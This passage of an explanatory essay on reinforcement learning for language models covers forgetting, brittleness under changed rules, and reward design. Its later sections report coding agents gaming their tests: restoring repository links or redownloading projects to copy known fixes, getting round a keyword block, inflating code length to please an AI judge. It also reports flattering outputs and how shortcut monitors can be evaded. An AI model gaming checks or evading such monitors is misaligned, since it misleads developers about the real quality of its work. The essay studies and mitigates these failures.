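|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 62.8% | 40.3% | 44.9% |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% | 53.1% |
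| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% | 50.9% |
| CPO | 69.7% | 67.3% | 64.3% |

This is the best support for Acemoglu's suspicion. After five rounds of ordinary RL, the model's average scores on benchmarks unrelated to the training fell by six to nine points. Some individual scores changed more than the averages. After GRPO, the score on questions about everyday photographs fell from 68.2% to 47.6%, while the score on one set of visual mathematics problems rose from 56.9% to 65.1%.

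RL still forgot less than imitation, as in *RL's Razor*, but its old scores no longer stayed "nearly unchanged". Luo and colleagues explain the difference by where researchers measure the model's drift. The usual KL penalty compares the old and new models on prompts from the current task. A model can stay close to its old self on financial charts while its answers about navigation change a great deal. They prove that the average loss of reward on an old task is at most

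$$B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,K},$$

where $B$ is the range of the reward, $H$ is the maximum length of an answer in tokens and $K$ is the average KL divergence per token on the old task's prompts. With a pass-or-fail reward and answers of up to 500 tokens, an average drift of 0.00004 per token guarantees a loss of no more than 10 points. The real loss may be much smaller, since this is only a ceiling.

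CPO needs no old data. After each task, it identifies the parameters that changed most and penalizes further changes to them. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen parameters hardly helped. Acemoglu is therefore right to pay attention to the parameters, but the harm seems to depend on which ones change. And if a small penalty can prevent most of the forgetting, training one model for many tasks doesn't have to cause this damage. CPO didn't prevent all of it, though, since the score on everyday photographs still fell to 49.4%.

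Developers also don't have to train on one task after another. Microsoft AI, for example, trained its specialist models separately and then merged them. Yin and colleagues did train in sequence, and found that the order mattered. Training on mathematics after conversation cut the AlpacaEval score from 61.2% to 52.2%, though the score on a second conversation benchmark barely changed. When mathematics came first, training on conversation afterwards raised the mathematics score from 79.8% to 83.2%, so later training can also improve a skill the model learned earlier.

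### Changing the rules after training

A test for brittleness has to change the task itself. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) used a card game in which the model must combine four numbers to make 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt stated the new rule. In a second task, the model trained to navigate city streets using compass directions, then had to use "left" and "right" instead.

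| Task under the new rule | Before | After imitation | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards shown as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation described in text, per step | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation with images, per step | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The model trained by imitation was very brittle. In navigation, it may have kept giving compass directions after the rule changed and they were no longer accepted as correct. RL improved performance under the changed rule in all four versions, the opposite of what one would expect from Acemoglu's argument.

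The study's title overstates the case for RL, though. A model that solves 15% of the card games under the new rule has not learned arithmetic in a way that carries over to slightly different problems. Chu and colleagues also had to use some imitation training first to make the model's answers consistent enough for RL to work. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) attributes the gap partly to data. It proposes filtering the examples used for imitation and cites cases where small models that imitated a stronger one reasoned better than models trained by RL.

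### When narrow training distorts judgement

Narrow rewards can also worsen a model's judgement within the domain it trains on. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to find counterexamples to false mathematical claims, with no true claims in the training set. They then tested whether the model would still recognize 347 true theorems as true.

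| Model | Valid counterexamples to false claims | True theorems recognized, in the training format | True theorems recognized, when asked "true or false" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 27% | 36% |
| After imitation | 35% | 0% | 21% |
| After imitation, then RL with partial credit | 50% | 34% | 73% |
| After imitation, then pass-or-fail RL | 50% | 65% | 84% |

After imitation training on only false claims, the model offered counterexamples to every claim. RL fixed this, even though it also used only false claims, but the fix depended on the reward. The version with partial credit awarded up to 0.35 for a neatly formatted counterexample that didn't work and deducted 0.30 for giving up. Pass-or-fail RL did neither. Zouak and colleagues attribute the difference to the partial credit, although the penalty for giving up would also push the model toward offering counterexamples.

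The two RL-trained models found counterexamples equally often, so a benchmark of that skill would have scored them the same, but one was nearly twice as likely to recognize a true theorem in the training format. This difference supports Acemoglu's claim that a narrow measure can hide a distortion. It also shows that a better-designed reward can avoid most of the harm.

RL can also distort a model by reducing the variety of its answers, as many of the pass@k experiments found, but this doesn't always happen. Yin and colleagues found that RL on mathematics or conversation improved results on AIME problems at every number of attempts up to 32, though in earlier studies the base models often needed more than 32 attempts to catch up.

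### Uneven rather than fragile

Toby Ord proposed a milder version of the worry in his essay for Oxford AIGI. He thinks RL teaches narrow skills in great depth, but that those skills transfer poorly to other tasks. DeepMind's superhuman Go program, for example, couldn't play tic-tac-toe. DeepMind also hoped that training a program on one Atari game would help it learn others, but it usually made the next game harder to learn.

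Pre-training text, by contrast, covers thousands of subjects that the developers never had in mind, so a better score on one subject used to be a sign of progress on many others. Ord hypothesizes that this link will weaken as companies rely more on RL, and that progress on chosen benchmarks will therefore mean less. Sutskever similarly suspects that RL makes models single-minded.

Those game-playing programs began with no general knowledge, while a language model begins RL with a great deal, which may be why practice in mathematics helped with programming. Even so, Ord's hypothesis fits the experiments better than the house of cards does. RL on mathematics left conversational ability far behind mathematical ability but did not reduce it, which makes a model uneven rather than fragile. Luo and colleagues' five rounds are the main exception. The models in these comparisons had at most 11 billion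 parameters, and Shenfeld and colleagues say nobody knows whether their rule holds for models as large as the leading companies'.

### Whether narrow models are the remedy

Acemoglu recommends simpler measures because he expects them to be harder to game. The counterexample experiment supports him, since the plain pass-or-fail reward did less harm than the more elaborate one. But simple measures aren't always safe, as the five unit tests for the date function showed. The pass-or-fail reward worked well because a program could check everything the researchers wanted, which is rarely possible for a legal opinion.

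He also recommends confining a model to one domain. If a model does only legal work, he argues, its efforts to meet legal targets shouldn't cause wider problems. They could still cause problems in the legal work itself. For example, if a law firm rewards a model for the share of its citations that a database confirms as real cases, the model can get the maximum reward by citing real cases that don't support the argument. Both the robot claw and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were working on narrow tasks.

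Confinement would limit how far such conduct could spread, but the protection comes from restricting what the model can reach. Without internet access, neither a legal model nor a general one can break into another company. Acemoglu partly allows for this, because he considers narrow applications of a general model more realistic than separate models. Training separate models would also give up benefits of transfer such as the 24 points that training on mathematics added to the programming score.

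Zhu and colleagues make a more precise case for specialists with a proposal they call verified specialization. A company would train a model for one domain and calculate its guaranteed accuracy before anyone used it. The guarantee holds only while the work resembles the training data, so a change in the law could end it. It also covers only the verifier's score. If a model gets full marks in training for citing real but irrelevant cases, the guarantee means that it will keep getting high marks for doing so with new clients.

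Their compact models suggest a way to get part of what Acemoglu wants. A company could leave the general model frozen and keep a file of under a kilobyte for each domain, loading one for legal work and another for programming. Training the legal file couldn't damage the model's programming ability, and removing it would restore the original model exactly. In these experiments, the compact models reached 84% to 97% of the accuracy that ordinary RL achieved. However, a model using a legal file trained on the wrong measure would still give bad legal advice.

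## Whether better rewards can answer the objections

Much of the dispute is about whether developers can build better measures, and defenders say they can. *The Verification Horizon*, a June 2026 paper by the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, reports that "targeted verification design can effectively suppress reward hacking" (Qwen Team, 2026). Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues likewise expect that a few corrections may be enough to fix many faulty rewards.

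Wang and colleagues, by contrast, regard reward hacking as a structural result of reducing complex human wishes to simple scores, so fixing individual loopholes would never end it. The Qwen team partly agrees, concluding that "no fixed reward function can remain effective as policy capability continues to grow". But it defends reward training on the grounds that developers can keep improving the checks as models improve.

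### What predictable gains show

In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU hours to study how results improve as RL gets more computing power. The results followed an S-shaped curve so closely that the researchers could predict the outcome of a 100,000 GPU-hour run from its early part. The curve levels off, so adding computing power eventually brings little further improvement.

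This is a good answer to the objection that RL is too erratic to build on. It is weaker evidence on whether the reward is right, because a model that steadily gets better at exploiting its tests could also produce a smooth curve. In one of the Qwen team's runs, the share of attempts that passed the tests stayed high while a growing share of the passes relied on shortcuts. When the team counted those passes as failures, the model's performance dropped sharply late in training.

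### Blocking the shortcuts

Developers can change how training uses a reward by feeding error messages back to the model or by telling it that a shortcut is allowed. The most direct way to improve the reward itself is to make the tests harder to cheat.

*Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes an attempt to do this for an open coding model with 80 billion parameters. The training tasks came partly from repairs to public software. The team removed each project's link to its online original, and any branches and tags that might contain the later repair. As the model became more capable, it learned to restore the link or download the project again. The team kept internet access on because the model needed it to install software and read documentation, but blocked any command that contained both a link to a code repository and a word such as "git", "curl" or "wget", and told the model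 that the action was prohibited.

Without this rule, the model learned to retrieve the known repair. After reading a selection of attempts, the team judged that the rule had "effectively eliminated" cheating. But a rule that searches for certain words can miss a command that gets the same file in another way. The average attempt also grew from 50 steps to 130, which the team interprets as a new ability to work on long tasks.

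*Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) reports the same two tricks, searching the project's history and downloading the original code. Its developers disabled Git, the tool that stores a project's history, and hid the folder containing that history. This is harder to get around, but it takes away a tool that programmers use every day.

*Multi-step SWE* (2026), a coding benchmark, treats the model's program as potentially hostile. The verifier rebuilds the program from its source code and runs it without permission to read the expected results or change the score. The tests also rule out easy guesses. In a task about web page layout, "display: block" is the right setting for most elements, so the verifier gives credit for an element only if all its layout values are correct.

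#### Watching how the model passes

Blocking known routes leaves routes that nobody has thought of. *The Verification Horizon* examined a Qwen model's attempts after the team had cleaned the project histories and cut off the internet for tasks that didn't need it. The model retrieved some version of the existing solution in 4.3% of attempts. Of those, 72% passed, compared with 60% of all attempts, so retrievals accounted for about one in 19 rewarded attempts.

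The team then added a monitor that reviewed each attempt's commands, internet use and file changes, and reduced the reward for suspicious shortcuts. After each stretch of training, an AI reviewer looked for new tricks to add to the monitor's list. The results below compare models trained without and with the monitor:

| Benchmark | All passes | Passes without a flagged shortcut | Passes with one |
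|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 77.8% → 65.7% | 36.5% → 65.0% | 41.4% → 0.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 74.5% → 67.2% | 50.7% → 66.3% | 23.8% → 0.8% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 54.0% → 50.4% | 33.4% → 50.3% | 20.6% → 0.1% |

The monitor lowered the ordinary score on every benchmark but greatly increased the number of apparently honest solutions. A developer who looked only at the first column would therefore have chosen the model that cheated more.

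Some of the increase comes from tasks that the unmonitored model could have solved honestly but got no credit for because it used a shortcut. A bigger weakness is that the same monitor set the penalties and counted the shortcuts afterwards. If training taught the model a trick that the monitor misses, the results would include it as honest work. A sealed test like Cursor's, or a review by people, would be a more independent check. Still, the monitor checks the model's actions, so the model can't escape it just by leaving the cheating out of its written reasoning.

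The Qwen team also used an AI judge to find tasks with unclear instructions or tests that didn't match the instructions. These faults were much more common among tasks the model never solved. Removing the faulty tasks improved results on two of the three benchmarks and left the third about the same. Removing them may also reduce cheating, if models learn to cheat mainly on tasks they can't solve honestly.

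### Grading against written criteria

Unit tests can't measure whether a web page looks good, so the Qwen team wrote a checklist for each of 671 web-design tasks. The checklists averaged about 26 items, covering things such as function, content and layout. An AI judge scored each page against its checklist, using the code and screenshots.

The judge ranked eight models much as people did, agreeing on the order of 24 or 25 of the 28 pairs. But it agreed with people on only 34% to 41% of comparisons between individual pages. Ties may explain part of this disagreement. The disagreement matters for RL because training uses the score of each page, whereas ranking models combines scores from hundreds of pages, so errors can average out.

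Models also learned to exploit the judge during RL by writing longer and longer code, which raised their scores. The team replaced this judge with one that uses the page. One model plans a series of clicks and other actions, a program carries them out in a real browser, and another model scores the recording along with the code. Under the new judge, code length stayed stable and test scores were higher. The improvement came from better evidence about whether the page worked, much as the white lines helped people see that the robot's claw was empty.

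People who use a model's work often have even better evidence. The Qwen team analyzed conversations between the company's senior engineers and a coding assistant. Another model labeled the engineers' replies as approving, disapproving or neutral. Excluding opening requests, 20% of the replies were disapproving and 3.5% were approving. Training that pushed the model away from the rejected work raised its score on SWE-bench Verified to 59.8%, compared with 54.2% for ordinary imitation of the same conversations.

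The team's claim that users are the most faithful verifiers seems truer of coding than of requests for opinions. An engineer who runs the code finds out whether it works, but someone who asks for an opinion may be unable to tell a good answer from a pleasing one, which could explain the flattering version of GPT-4o.

### Correcting a reward with comparisons

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues start with a human-written reward and learn a correction to add to it. They train a policy on the current reward, collect preferences between its attempts and those of a reference policy, adjust the correction to fit those preferences, and repeat.

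Suppose a boat gets 120 points for circling and 100 for finishing a race, but the person prefers finishing. Either raising the reward for finishing or lowering the reward for circling would fix the ranking. The method favors lowering it, because many known cases of reward hacking come from rewards that are too high for some unwanted behavior. It also favors leaving the reward unchanged where it already matches the person's preferences.

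On a set of tasks designed to provoke reward hacking, the method matched or beat the alternatives, including learning a reward from scratch, and it needed far fewer comparisons. But a program generated the preferences in these experiments. A real person might prefer a polished but made-up answer to a correct one, and the correction would then make the reward worse.

### Preparing for every plausible reward

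Even a corrected reward is a single guess about what people want. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) proposes training a model to do well under every true reward the proxy might plausibly stand for.

They build on the definition in *Correlated Proxies*, under which the proxy and the true reward have a correlation $r$ on the starting model's behavior. Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the set of all rewards with that correlation and with a fixed average and spread. The objective is

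$$\max_\pi\;\min_{R\in\mathcal{R}}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[R].$$

Training searches for the policy $\pi$ with the highest worst-case value, meaning its lowest value under any reward in the set.

The opponent's best choice has an exact formula. Putting it into the objective, and dropping constants that don't affect which policy is best, gives

$$\max_\pi\; r\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[P]-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)-\mathbb{E}_\pi[P]^2}.$$

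Here $P$ is the proxy score, rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the starting model's answers. The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model $\pi_0$. For a single prompt it is

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_0(y)}-1.$$

The first term of the objective rewards a high proxy score, and the second penalizes changes that the proxy score doesn't justify. The penalty is large for favoring answers that the starting model rarely gave. If the trained model always gives an answer that the starting model gave half the time, the divergence is 1. If the starting model gave that answer 1% of the time, the divergence is 99. The corresponding KL divergences are only 0.7 and 4.6.

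The example of the correct answer A, the vague answer B and the polished fabrication C shows what this does. The starting model gives them 50%, 49% and 1% of the time, and the correlation is about 0.95. With only three answers, exactly two rewards have that correlation and the same average and spread as the true values:

| Answer | Proxy score | First possible true value | Second possible true value |
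|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 1 | 0.94 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.21 |
| C | 0.95 | 0 | 2.39 |

The starting model gives C so rarely that the correlation doesn't show whether C is worthless or very valuable. A policy that always gives C might therefore be worth nothing, while one that always gives A is worth at least 0.94. The best policy under the new objective gives A 97.5% of the time and C 2.5%, and is worth about 0.975 whichever reward is the true one.

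This is better than the best KL penalty's 0.93 in the same example. But the policy still fabricates more often than the starting model did, as a hedge in case C is valuable. The result also depends on the assumed correlation. Any value up to about 0.998 gives the same mixture here, but above that the proxy counts as reliable enough for the method to always give C.

Liu and colleagues prove that their objective never overstates how much a policy improves on the starting model, with improvement measured in standard deviations of the true reward. The guarantee requires the true reward to be in the set, and it covers only policies that do nothing outside what the starting model sometimes does. If the starting model had never produced C, the correlation would give no information about C's value.

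They tested the method in five settings, including traffic control, pandemic policy and blood-sugar management. In the one setting that used RLHF, a language model with 70 million parameters supplied the proxy reward and one with 8 billion supplied the true reward. The method had better worst-case results than the one proposed in *Correlated Proxies*, and its true rewards were competitive. The worst-case comparison somewhat favors the new method, which trains for worst-case reward. Some policies also reached situations that the starting policy never did. The researchers left those attempts out of the worst-case scores and reported how often they occurred.

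Part of the improvement may come from measuring more accurately how far the policy has moved. When Liu and colleagues used a more accurate estimate of this distance with the older method, its worst-case results improved too.

### Whether checking is easier than doing

All these repairs need a way to tell good work from bad. Developers usually assume that this is easier than doing the work, just as multiplying two large primes is easier than factoring their product. The Qwen team argues that the reverse is now true for coding agents, which can write complex programs more easily than anyone can check them.

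Its evidence comes from 104 tasks in which a model had to build a whole software project from a description. An AI evaluator inspected up to four versions of each project, and the team compared its scores with the results of the original project's tests. Early evaluators often read the code without running it. Some repaired the code before grading it, or explained away failed tests. Better instructions raised the share of tasks in which the evaluator picked the best version from 58% to 67%, but even more detailed instructions lowered it to 60%. Claude Opus 4.7, the best evaluator tested, reached 70%.

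Using an evaluator to choose training examples helped only a little. A model that imitated 9,139 approved attempts scored 23.5 on the project-building test, compared with 21.6 for one that imitated the same number of randomly chosen attempts. A model trained on all 19,050 available attempts, about twice as many, scored 24.8 without an evaluator.

These results show that checking a project is hard, but not that it is harder than building one, because there is no common scale for comparing the two. The team also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no single method can decide, for every program, whether it behaves as intended. Developers can still check particular programs, or require models to write programs that are easy to check.

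Checking a model's work stays easy when the checker has information the model lacks. If the answer to a mathematics problem is known, a strong model's answer is as easy to grade as a weak one's. This advantage shrinks when models also have to supply the checks. For some of Qwen3-Coder-Next's training, models wrote several candidate tests for each task, and the team kept those that best matched the majority of independently written solutions. If most of the solutions make the same mistake about leap years, the tests kept will require that mistake.

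*Veritas* (2026), which describes a system for writing verifiers automatically, notes that a developer writing a verifier for a new task usually has no attempts yet to test it on, and no record of which attempts should pass. An error in the verifier may therefore go unnoticed until the model has started to exploit it during training.

As a model gets stronger, the solutions a checker accepts can become more or less likely to be correct, depending on how often the model's remaining mistakes pass. Suppose a checker accepts every correct solution and 5% of wrong ones. If the model is right half the time, 4.8% of the accepted solutions are wrong. If a stronger model is right 90% of the time, only 0.6% are. But if the stronger model has learned to write wrong solutions that pass half the time, the share rises to 5.3%.

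The Qwen team's answer is to keep updating the checker along with the model. Wang and colleagues warn that models and evaluators that adapt to each other often end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them. Both could be right, because an AI reviewer that reads new attempts can find tricks that leave traces but may miss a mistake that it would make itself. Hidden tests, user complaints and occasional expert checks can reveal such mistakes because they provide evidence from outside the training process.

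### Whether the alternatives avoid proxies

The critics' alternatives have the same problem, because Sutton's measured consequences and Acemoglu's narrow targets are still proxies. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, instead favors a system that learns a model of how the world works and uses it to plan. The system could test a plan in its model before acting, and developers could give it a new goal without retraining its knowledge of the world.

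*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that planning has its own version of reward hacking. A world model is exploitable if it ranks one policy above another that would do better in the real world. Suppose a delivery firm only wants its parcels to arrive on time. Parcels sent over the bridge arrive on time 90% of the time, and parcels sent by ferry 80%. If the training data for the firm's planning system includes few storms, its world model may estimate 95% for the ferry. The system will then choose the ferry, even though its goal is exactly right.

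The paper proves that exploitation is essentially unavoidable when the planner can choose from a large enough set of policies, unless the world model ranks them all correctly or all as equal. Limiting the planner to a finite set of policies offers less protection than it does against reward hacking, because the conditions that guarantee a useful unhackable proxy do not guarantee a safe world model. As with reward hacking, even a tiny reversal counts as exploitation, so the result doesn't show how much a planner would lose.

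Planning over a shorter period helps because small prediction errors build up over fewer steps. The paper derives a safe horizon within which a planner can avoid a relaxed form of exploitation. Long tasks are therefore hard for planners too, and they are also the tasks where a final pass-or-fail reward carries the least information per token.

A planner also has to score the outcomes it predicts, so it needs an objective as well as a world model, and either can be wrong. Turner's argument that RL need not produce reward-seeking agents doesn't apply to such planners.

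Training a model to imitate examples instead of maximising a score still requires someone to decide which examples are worth imitating. Human examples contain mistakes, and a model trained on public code can learn common security flaws along with good habits. Many of the examples now come from other models. In Qwen3-Coder-Next's supervised fine-tuning, one AI agent ran proposed code to see whether it helped the user, and another model compared answers for accuracy, usefulness and style. Those judgements are also proxy rewards, though the model being trained has less opportunity to exploit them when it only imitates the answers that passed.
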